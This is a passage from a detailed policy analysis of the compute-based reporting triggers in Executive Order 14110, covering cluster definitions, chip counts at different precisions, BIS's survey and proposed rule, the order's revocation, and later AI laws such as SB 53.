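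None of the three written testimonies proposed a separate threshold for biological models, so if RAND suggested the biological trigger of 10^23 operations, it did so elsewhere. Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could help non-state actors carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. But the specifically biological measures in the testimony were checks on DNA manufacturers' customers and screening of DNA orders above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs (the paired units of the DNA double helix).

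### The dispute over RAND's role

The similarities between the testimony and the order became part of a political dispute. In a September 2024 letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Cruz alleged that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order. He cited Politico's report of written drafts and argued that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations.

The order covered several of the subjects in Alstott's proposals, but it often required only information where Alstott had wanted rules. Alstott wanted to require the owners of large clusters to protect them against hackers and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. The order asked owners for little more than each cluster's location and total computing power. Alstott also wanted independent assessments of the most powerful models, with the possibility of holding back unsafe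 ones, but the order did not require companies to get approval for anything.

According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the order, though a RAND spokesperson later mentioned only initial recommendations. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to reply and to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order. No public reply is known, so RAND's account comes mainly from Cruz's summary of what it told the press.

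Cruz also accused RAND of having ties to companies that stood to benefit. Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks and related subjects, according to the letter. The letter called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, which is misleading. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes it as funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic.

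These connections are a fair reason to want to know what RAND wrote, but they do not show that the cluster trigger favoured large AI companies. The trigger's size suggests that it did not, because a threshold of about 50,000 chips applied the duty only to the largest owners and exempted the smaller ones that Matheny's original figure would have included.

The testimony is good evidence that RAND's leaders promoted cluster reporting and the figure of 10^26 before the order adopted both. It does not show who wrote section 4.2, since anyone at the White House could have borrowed from it. It also does not explain the choice of 10^20, which appears in none of the three documents.

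### A cluster sized for general models

The relationship between the triggers suggests one possible explanation for that number. The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

time = training compute ÷ (capacity × utilisation)

At 30% utilisation, a cluster at the trigger of 10^20 operations per second needs about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth as fast needs more than a year, and one ten times as fast needs less than four days. If the drafters started from 10^26, had in mind a training run of a month or two, and wanted the cluster trigger to be a power of ten as well, 10^20 was the natural choice. The two numbers are consistent with this reasoning, but no document shows that the drafters followed it.

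The table applies the same calculation to the RAND figures and to a cluster one-thousandth the size of the order's trigger. It uses a speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, as implied by Fist's estimate.

| Cluster | Chips | Peak operations per second | Time to 10^26 (general trigger) | Time to 10^23 (biological trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order's trigger | 50,000 | 10^20 | 39 days | 56 minutes |
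| Alstott's example | 10,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 193 days | 4.6 hours |
| Matheny's example | 1,000 | 2 × 10^18 | 5.3 years | 46 hours |
| A thousandth of the order's trigger | 50 | 10^17 | 106 years | 39 days |

Even for general models, the two triggers didn't match exactly, since a developer willing to train for 100 days needed only about 40% of the computing capacity at which the cluster trigger applied. But training on a much smaller cluster would have taken a very long time, so the cluster trigger would have covered much of the hardware suitable for such models.

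The order set the trigger for biological models at a thousandth of the general one but did not lower the cluster trigger to match. A cluster of 50 chips, or about 100 at the precision most training uses, could reach the biological trigger in the same 39 days. Evo 2, the biological model with the most known training compute, was trained on 2,048 chips. At the speed per chip used in the table, those chips had about 4% of the capacity that made a cluster reportable.

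A biological developer could have rented part of a much larger, reportable cluster, and the cluster owner's report would have contained nothing about biology. Officials also could not have detected the training by comparing reports with computing capacity. The year of computing that could train nine models at the general trigger could train about 9,500 at the biological one, so a single biological run would have been far too small to notice.

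Lowering the cluster trigger to 10^17 operations per second for biology would not have solved the problem. A hundred H100s fit in about 13 eight-chip servers and draw about 70 kilowatts, which makes them much easier to overlook than a cluster that needs 35 megawatts. Many companies and universities could own that many chips, and officials could not have told from their reports which ones were training biological models. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules, and they list dangerous narrow models that use little compute as a limit of their approach. For biological models, the government would have had to rely on developers to report their own training.

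## Which clusters did the definition catch, and which did it miss?

No publicly known cluster was clearly above the trigger of 10^20 operations per second when Biden signed the order. Three or four probably were by the end of 2024, but only if their owners used the higher of two common measures of speed, and the order did not say which to use. The definition missed clusters just below the trigger, which can do the same work in slightly more time. It also missed groups of smaller clusters in different places, even if a developer used them together to train one model.

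### The four conditions

The order's text in the Federal Register set four conditions. The machines had to be in a single data centre, a fast network had to connect them, their combined peak speed had to be 10^20 operations per second, and that speed had to be "for training AI".

The first condition excluded computing power that a company spreads across several cities, however well it connects them. It was less clear how the condition applied to large sites, because the order did not define a data centre. OpenAI uses a site in Goodyear, Arizona, that Microsoft appears to own. Epoch AI estimates in its list of AI clusters that the site had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by October 2024, with about 32,000 in each building. If a data centre is a whole campus, this was one large cluster and arguably above the trigger, but if it is a single building, the site had several clusters, each well below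 the trigger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts a contiguous campus as one system. That makes more sense, since machines in neighbouring buildings can easily work on the same task.

Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of links joins them. If machine A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C count as connected even without a direct cable. Large clusters depend on such chains, because their servers communicate through layers of switches. Without the word "transitively", an owner could have argued that hardly any of the machines were connected. The word also stopped owners from treating two halves of a cluster as separate while a fast link still joined them. But it also made the definition rather broad. A single link of just over 100 gigabits per second would have merged two halls of 30,000 chips each into one cluster, although it would be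 much too slow for training a model across both in the usual way.

The third condition was based on "theoretical maximum" speed, so machines counted in full even if they were idle or used inefficiently.

"For training AI" could refer to what the owner did with the cluster or to what the cluster could do. The second reading is better, because owners had to report that they possessed a cluster but not how anyone used it. On this reading, the phrase excluded machines such as Bitcoin miners, which perform enormous numbers of integer operations but can't train a model.

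### How many chips make 10^20?

The order counted any mathematical operation on whole or floating-point numbers and set no minimum precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact but lets the chip work faster. Nvidia (2022) explained when it introduced the H100 that going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage needed and doubles the speed.

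Developers can set some of a model's parameters to zero so that the chip can skip the multiplications involving them, a technique called sparsity. It can double a chip's speed again, but only for models prepared this way. According to Nvidia's A100 data sheet (2021), sparsity helps more readily with running models than with training them.

Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with sparsity. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but according to a footnote in an Nvidia data sheet, the speed is half that without sparsity.

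The number of chips needed to reach the trigger is therefore:

chips = 10^20 ÷ peak speed of one chip

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach the order's threshold. The table gives the number of chips needed for four generations of Nvidia chips. The Blackwell figures come from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 system, and the figures for Rubin, the 2026 generation, come from its specifications for Vera Rubin.

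| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 321,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 25,300 |
| Blackwell (in GB200) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | Not listed |

For the H100, the highest count is four times the lowest. Tim Fist's estimate of around 50,000 chips matches the 8-bit figure without sparsity.

That was probably the best reading of the order in 2023. The words "theoretical maximum" favour the fastest available speed, while "for training AI" favours a speed that developers can use for training. Pilz and colleagues report that training had moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and partly to 8-bit ones by early 2025, and Nvidia designed the H100's 8-bit floating-point format for training as well as for running models. The A100's 8-bit speed, however, is for integers, which Nvidia associates with running models,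 so 321,000 is the more reasonable figure for that chip.

Under the same reading, a much smaller cluster of newer chips would reach the trigger. Nvidia lists a training speed for Rubin only at 4 bits, 35 quadrillion operations per second per chip, so about 2,900 chips in 40 racks would be enough. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt site, so 2,900 would need about 7 megawatts. A cluster of H100s that reaches the trigger at 8 bits draws about 35 megawatts, even before cooling.

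The order could have avoided most of this ambiguity by weighting each operation by its number of bits, as Jason Matheny's proposal for "bit operations" apparently did. An H100 performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8, but each involves twice as many bits, so the weighted total is the same at either precision. The method works less well for Rubin, whose 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed.

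### BIS's revised definition

In September 2024, BIS proposed a new definition in the Federal Register, as part of a reporting rule that never took effect. The new definition made four main changes.

BIS measured speed "without sparsity", which ruled out the lowest chip counts in the table. It also meant that an owner who copied the largest number from a manufacturer's website would no longer get the wrong answer.

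It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. AI chips usually perform the pair in a single step, so an owner could have counted it as one operation and halved the cluster's official speed. At 8-bit precision, that would have put a cluster of 100,000 H100s just below the trigger instead of at twice its level. BIS described counting two as the industry convention, and manufacturers already counted this way.

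The third change dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. A site like the one in Arizona would then have counted as one cluster, however many buildings it had, if the network between them was fast enough. Clusters in different cities might also have counted together, but this is less certain. BIS referred to "networking" in its introduction but kept the order's phrase "data center networking" in the regulation itself, so an owner could have argued that a cable between two cities is not part of a data centre's network. If such cables did count, a chain of fast links might have joined all of a large cloud company's sites into one cluster, and officials would have learned little from that about where anyone could train a large model.

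Finally, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It gave no reason, though the new minimum fits a change in hardware. In its performance comparisons, Nvidia connected A100s with links that carry 200 gigabits per second and H100s with links that carry 400. BIS did not say whether the minimum applied to each link or to each server. A minimum for each link would have excluded the older type, but a minimum for each server might have excluded neither, since AI servers commonly have several links. The choice made little practical difference, because even at 8-bit precision an A100 cluster would have needed 160,000 chips to reach the trigger. The higher minimum might have mattered more for links between sites, where a slower connection would have kept two clusters from counting as one.

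The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) called this a higher threshold than the order's. The network speed threshold was higher, but dropping the single-site condition could have brought in clusters that the order excluded.

BIS did not specify a numerical precision, so a cluster's calculated capacity could still vary by a factor of two for the H100 and more than four for Rubin. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, but did not explain the range. Elon Musk's xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online nine days before the proposal appeared. Their combined capacity was 1% below the trigger if measured at 16 bits and twice the trigger if measured at 8 bits.

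### The clusters in Epoch AI's data

According to its *GPU Clusters Documentation*, Epoch AI calculates a cluster's speed by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed without sparsity, using the fastest of the 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit figures. This method is close to the best reading of the order. The table also gives the 16-bit speed and includes several clusters that fell below the order's threshold. Speeds are in operations per second.

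| Cluster | First running | Chips | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Above the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda Labs | Dec 2023 | 32,000 H100s and H200s | 3.2 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 | No |
| Meta (each of two) | Mar 2024 | 24,576 H100s | 2.4 × 10^19 | 4.9 × 10^19 | No |
| xAI Colossus, first phase | Sept 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 | At 8 bits |
| OpenAI/Microsoft, Arizona | Oct 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 | At 8 bits |
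| Meta | Oct 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 | At 8 bits |
| Tesla Cortex | Late 2024 | 50,000 H100s | 4.9 × 10^19 | 9.9 × 10^19 | No, by 1% |
| El Capitan (US government) | Nov 2024 | 44,544 AMD chips | 4.4 × 10^19 | 8.7 × 10^19 | No |
| Oracle | Nov 2024 | 65,536 H200s | 6.5 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 | At 8 bits |
| xAI Colossus, second phase | Feb 2025 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 2.0 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^20 | Yes |

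The 2023 figures may be too high. Lambda, a cloud company, offered its customers up to 32,000 chips, but Epoch AI could not tell whether they formed one cluster or several. The same uncertainty applies to the 20,000 H100s that Amazon advertised in July 2023. Even if each was a single cluster, neither exceeded the trigger when performance is counted without sparsity.

Whether the 2024 clusters met the definition depends almost entirely on numerical precision. At 8 bits, the three clusters of 100,000 H100s were well above the trigger, as was Oracle's if the company built it at the advertised size. At 16 bits, none of them was clearly above it, although Meta's might just have reached it. A press report described Meta's cluster as slightly larger than 100,000 chips, and about 101,100 would have been enough.

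The second phase of Colossus was the first known cluster above the trigger on either count. Epoch AI dates it to 18 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order, but notes some evidence that it was running by early December 2024. So perhaps no American cluster was clearly reportable while the order was in force.

Other clusters above the trigger may have gone unreported. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025. Google's clusters are especially hard for it to track, because Google uses its own chips and publishes little about where it puts them. Missing clusters are probably smaller on average than the ones in the table, because it is hard to hide 100,000 chips, but Google could well have had one above the trigger.

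### Growth since 2024

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, with about half of that growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. At that rate, the world's fastest cluster has less than a sixth of the speed of the new leader two years later. A fixed trigger therefore soon covers clusters that are no longer exceptional.

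The largest sites have since grown faster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) finds that the largest data center's capacity has doubled every seven months since the first phase of Colossus. At that pace, the largest site would have about 16 times the capacity of the first Colossus by December 2026, or about 32 times the trigger at 8 bits. xAI's next site, Colossus 2, was due to have 550,000 Blackwell chips, with a speed of 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. That is 14 times the trigger, or 28 times if its owner counted at 8 bits.

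Total capacity has also grown. Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100 equivalents" by dividing their peak speed at 8 bits by that of an H100. On this measure, the trigger is about 50,500 H100 equivalents. The AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks had 5.2 million in operation at the end of March 2026, about a hundred times as many, and it estimated that they had only 26% of the world's capacity. These figures are for whole sites, so they do not establish how many separate clusters would meet the definition, but the number must be far higher than the three or four of late 2024.

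Clusters above the trigger are also no longer limited to a few large American technology companies. A planned Japanese facility for industrial AI, with 27,500 Rubin chips, would exceed the trigger even at 16-bit precision. Together AI, a much smaller cloud company than Amazon or Microsoft, planned a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips that would exceed it at 8-bit precision.

### Longer runs and several sites

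A cluster just below the trigger is almost as useful as one just above it. A cluster at the trigger takes 39 days to perform 10^26 operations. One that was 1% slower would take only about nine hours longer, but its owner would have had nothing to report. Measured by its 8-bit speed, Tesla's Cortex was only about 530 H100s short of the trigger. At 30% of its 16-bit speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in 78 days.

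Any numerical threshold has such near misses. Training across several sites is a bigger problem because it can leave a very large amount of computing power unreported. Suppose a company has a cluster of 4 × 10^19 operations per second at each of three sites. Together they are 20% faster than a cluster at the trigger. If the company could link them without losing any speed, it could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 32 days, and none of the three clusters would be reportable.

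Training across distant sites would be somewhat slower, because connections between sites are slower than those inside a building. But electricity gives companies a strong reason to accept this. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect companies to spread training runs over several locations so that each needs less power.

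Cloud companies also had many smaller clusters for ordinary commercial reasons. Google told customers in 2023 that it could build clusters of up to 26,000 H100s, about half the trigger when measured at 8-bit precision, and that it was working on several in its largest regions. The order counted each cluster separately, even if one customer rented them all.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists spreading training across reporting boundaries as one way to get around compute thresholds, and notes that the order relied on companies' self-reported figures. BIS's revision might have brought some groups of sites under the reporting requirement, but not those joined by links of 300 gigabits per second or less.

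These gaps did not affect the duty to report models, since the general trigger counted every operation used in training, wherever the machines were.

They mattered more for the order's planned reporting rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose other criteria, a training run by such a customer counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition. A foreign developer could therefore have trained a model above the general trigger on 50,000 H100s in one American data centre, or on smaller clusters in several, and the cloud company would not have had to report it under those criteria.

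## How did the Commerce Department apply the triggers before the order was revoked?

The Commerce Department collected reports through one survey in January 2024, and the permanent reporting rule it proposed that September never took effect. The department left the biological trigger to a separate survey. No known public record shows that it sent this survey or that any developer of a biological model ever reported.

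### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It later wrote in the Federal Register that answering was mandatory and that it had selected companies it believed were building, or planned to build, potential dual-use foundation models, but it did not name them. BIS wrote that the survey gathered information required by section 4.2(a), which contains the reporting duties for both models and clusters, so it may have asked about clusters too. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in its September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

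Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, and the survey was the only known way the Secretary did so. It reached only companies that BIS had already identified, so other companies had nothing to answer. This hardly mattered for chatbots, because the companies training the largest ones were well known, but it mattered more for biological models, whose developers were more varied and less well known.

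For example, officials drawing up a list in January 2024 could easily have missed EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, because it did not introduce itself to the public until that June, with $142 million in seed funding. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, reported that its founder had led a team of a dozen scientists that Meta disbanded in August 2023. In its announcement, *ESM3*, the company wrote that it believed nobody had used more compute to train a biological model. It promised to assess its models' risks before release and to keep people in government informed, but did not mention the order or a report to Commerce.

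The lack of a public record is weak evidence that nobody reported. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit in these surveys, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. EvolutionaryScale or another developer could have reported in confidence.

### The September 2024 proposal

BIS released its proposed rule on 9 September 2024, published it in the Federal Register two days later and took comments until 11 October. The proposal would have required companies to identify themselves to BIS.

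Anyone training a model above the general trigger or acquiring a cluster above the cluster trigger, or planning to do either within six months, would have had to email BIS every quarter. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, with 30 days to answer, and could have asked for clarification within a further seven days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

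The six-month horizon would have given officials early notice of most large training runs, because companies plan them well ahead. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run in May would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July.

BIS wrote the rule's cluster provisions less carefully. The rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, whereas the order had also covered possessing one. An owner whose cluster was already running when the rule took effect could have argued that it had no new activity to report. The subjects that BIS's questions had to cover all concerned models. They did not include a cluster's location or total computing power, the main facts that the order required cluster owners to report. BIS could still have asked about them, because its list of subjects was open-ended.

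In the proposal, BIS also defined "company" to include any organized group of people, and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. This would have closed the gap that arguably let a university train a reportable model without disclosing it. But the proposed rule covered only models above 10^26 operations, which universities do not train. The gap mattered for biological models, and closing it there depended on whether the separate survey would use the same definition.

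Wilfully ignoring a BIS survey carries at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' commentary. The fine would be trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The prison term might have worried executives more, but according to the article, the rule was unlikely to have much effect.

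### The separate biological survey

BIS mentioned the biological trigger in only one sentence of the proposal, writing that models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations "will be addressed in a separate survey". The future tense suggests that the January survey had not covered these models. BIS did not say when it would send the new survey, who would receive it, or why biological models needed a separate one.

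A separate survey made sense because questions written for chatbot developers, such as whether a model helps novices acquire weapons, do not suit a protein design tool, and because the respondents would have been different. But if BIS had again sent the survey only to companies it had identified, it would have missed any that trained a large biological model privately.

In October 2024 NIST, another part of the Commerce Department, published the Federal Register notice *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), which concerned how such models might be misused and was not the missing survey. Its examples included automated laboratories and tools for designing proteins, small molecules and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). Many of these would have been outside the biological trigger regardless of their compute, because they do not learn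 mainly from sequences.

### Between zero and 15 companies

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the rule to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 respondents, that would be about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

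Zero was a plausible lower limit for general models, since Heim and Koessler noted that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Such a wide range still seems odd, given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, since a precise number for such a small group could reveal something about its members.

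The estimate could be correct only because BIS had excluded biological models. ESM3 had exceeded the biological trigger by a factor of ten three months earlier, so at least one American company was over that threshold. The upper limit of 15 might still have been correct if BIS had included these models, since so few are known to have passed 10^23 operations. But BIS's description of the companies would have been wrong, because it said that exceeding the thresholds took "vast computing power", and a start-up could afford 10^23 operations.

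A federal agency proposing a rule must normally analyze its effect on small businesses and non-profits, unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of them. BIS made that certification on the ground that only large technology companies would have to report. It cited a size standard that defined a small business as one with annual revenue of up to $47 million and no more than 1,500 employees. EvolutionaryScale, which had only just announced itself, was almost certainly below both limits, and an independent non-profit such as the Arc Institute might have counted as a small organization.

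Including biological models would have made the certification harder to defend, though perhaps still possible, since a handful of developers may not be a "substantial number". BIS did not give this difficulty as a reason for the separate survey.

### Comments on the proposal

BIS invited comments on the quarterly reporting schedule, the thresholds and how to store the sensitive information it would collect. Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, supported the proposal in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* as a clear way to carry out the reporting requirements for both models and clusters. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, also wanted the government to have this information and suggested ways to strengthen the requirements for model developers.

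The suggestion most relevant to the triggers came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and outsiders. Depending on how BIS designed it, the channel could have brought in warnings about a small but worrying biological tool, or about a developer that had wrongly decided its model was exempt, but it would not have helped with a model that nobody thought worth reporting.

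### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) of the order dealt with foreigners who train models on rented American computers. Commerce proposed a rule for this on 29 January 2024, three days after BIS sent its survey. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that the rule would have required cloud companies to verify and report their foreign customers' identities, and to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, noted that cloud companies would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers identified customers.

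The order's default test for foreign customers' training runs was narrower than its test for domestic models. A foreign customer's run had to exceed the general compute trigger and use a cluster that exceeded the cluster trigger, and there was no lower trigger for biological models. If the Chinese developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had rented their chips from an American cloud company, the default test would not have required that company to report the run. The omission fits the purpose of section 4.2(c), which was to stop foreign hackers from using American computers, but it left out the foreign developers of biological models whom the domestic reporting duty could not easily reach.

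Cloud companies worried about having to judge their customers' models. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (April 2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked that cloud companies be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications. This is reasonable for a model's purpose, which a cloud company cannot easily see, but it is a poor safeguard against a customer who wants to hide something. A company could at least have checked what a customer certified about compute against its billing records.

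Commerce is not known to have finished this rule either. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden used the Defense Production Act because it let the government demand information without a new law from Congress. Critics, many of them Republicans and free-market groups, objected that he was regulating commercial software with a law meant for supplying the military and responding to emergencies.

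The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In its September proposal, BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was building such models and who had the hardware to do so.

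BIS then extended the argument to safety. It said officials needed companies' test results because the armed forces can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, and needed to know about security because they can't rely on one that an enemy could sabotage. Officials also needed to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare industry's defences, since hostile governments or terrorists might use the same models to develop weapons.

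The first part of this argument is stronger than the last. Asking who makes an important product, and with what equipment, is ordinary work under the Act. BIS surveys normally cover subjects such as production, supply chains, finances and research. Questions about whether a chatbot might copy itself or help a terrorist look much more like product safety regulation, even if the answers would also interest the military. The critics could also point out that the Act allows demands for information needed to enforce or administer it. They could add that a standing duty to disclose future plans every quarter is more than a study.

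The government had a good reply to objections about the form of the duty, since the Act explicitly mentions regulations and lets the president decide what is necessary. The Act also defines national defence to include homeland security. On the wording alone, the cluster duty was probably the easiest to defend, because it required little more than an inventory of industrial equipment.

The biological trigger would have been harder to defend. BIS drew all its examples of military uses from equipment, intelligence and cybersecurity, and none from biology. It could have argued that the government needed biological models for vaccines or for detecting attacks, but it did not. It would have had to rely mostly on the danger of weapons, the part of its case furthest from industrial supply. No court is known to have ruled on any of these issues before Trump ended the programme.

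### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Trump confirmed the revocation that March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

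Executive Order 14179, signed three days after Order 14148, dealt with actions already taken under Biden's order, though some documents credit it with the revocation itself. It told agencies to review those actions and rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's policy, according to a later version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on AI regulation. Order 14148 had also told two White House officials to review such actions.

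The reporting rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked, so no company had to comply with it. FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which tracks the proposal, lists no final rule. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal. BIS had only 101 days between the end of the comment period and the revocation to finish the rule. Even if it had finished before the new year, companies would have reached only one quarterly deadline, on 15 January, before the revocation.

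The cloud proposal kept part of its legal basis because it also relied on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term and did not revoke. In his March letter, he said the national emergency over such activity remained in effect. Commerce could therefore still have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but the instruction to make them report large AI training runs had come from Biden's order.

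The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order under which Commerce conducts its industry surveys. BIS could in principle have surveyed AI developers again, including on biological models, but no presidential order now directed it to.

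## Do later laws and proposals set separate triggers for biology or clusters?

None of the main AI laws passed since Executive Order 14110 has a separate compute trigger for biological models or computing clusters. Two 2024 bills kept the cluster trigger of 10^20 operations per second, but neither became law. No known later bill kept the biological trigger of 10^23 operations. Most American legislators kept only the general trigger of 10^26 operations.

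California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. At the U.S. federal level, the thresholds appear only in bills, including the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* and *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two more in 2026, one to halt AI data centre construction and one, with Representative Greg Casar, to ban superintelligence. The lowest hardware threshold is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

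| Text | Status | Threshold for models | Separate biological trigger? | Cluster or site trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | No | 10^20 operations per second |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Expired, January 2025 | 10^26 | No, though it names biology | 10^20 operations per second |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 for the strictest duties | No, though it names biological sequences | No |
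| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | No | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, September 2025 | 10^26 | No | No |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Bill, March 2026 | None | No | 20 megawatts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, September 2026 | Defined by capability | A banned capability, with no number | None in the sponsors' summary |
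| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal, November 2025 | Ban above 10^24, monitoring above 10^22 | No | 16 H100 chips or equivalent |

### Biology at the general threshold

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act came closest to keeping a rule for biological models. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it a month before Trump revoked Biden's order. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber capabilities.

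This wording avoided two problems in the order. Developers would not have had to work out whether biological sequences made up most of their training data, because the test was the model's purpose. They also could not have argued that a biological model was too narrow to count. But the bill gave these models the same compute threshold as chatbots. Evo 2 would have needed 44 times as much training compute to be covered.

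The sponsors did not explain why they dropped the lower number. Their findings cite testimony about "broadly capable, general purpose frontier AI models" from a September 2023 hearing where RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed oversight of large clusters. They also wanted rules that would not keep new companies out of the industry. That aim may have influenced their choice, because the bill went much further than requiring reports. Officials could have prohibited a model's release and fined violators up to $1 million a day, and knowingly releasing a prohibited model could have led to ten years in prison. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have extended those powers to start-ups such as EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3.

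The bill required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could contribute to biological and similar threats.

California's SB 53 has two requirements that exclude narrow biological models. A model must have used more than 10^26 operations, and it must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and designed to produce general outputs. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, but only when the help comes from a model above the threshold.

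California's politicians knew about this gap. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 figure. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. So the state postponed the problem and asked its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions each year. New York's legislators took a similar approach, and amendments in 2026 brought the RAISE Act close to California's law.

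The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, also uses 10^26 operations in its definition. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarizes bills, the Secretary of Energy could replace that definition if Congress approved.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would use licensed private organizations to audit AI developers. The key definitions listed in the House's *Section-by-Section Summary* include "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", terms that California also uses, but not biological models or computing clusters. The draft appeared soon after a White House order on AI security and Illinois's passage of a frontier model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

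### A ban based on capabilities

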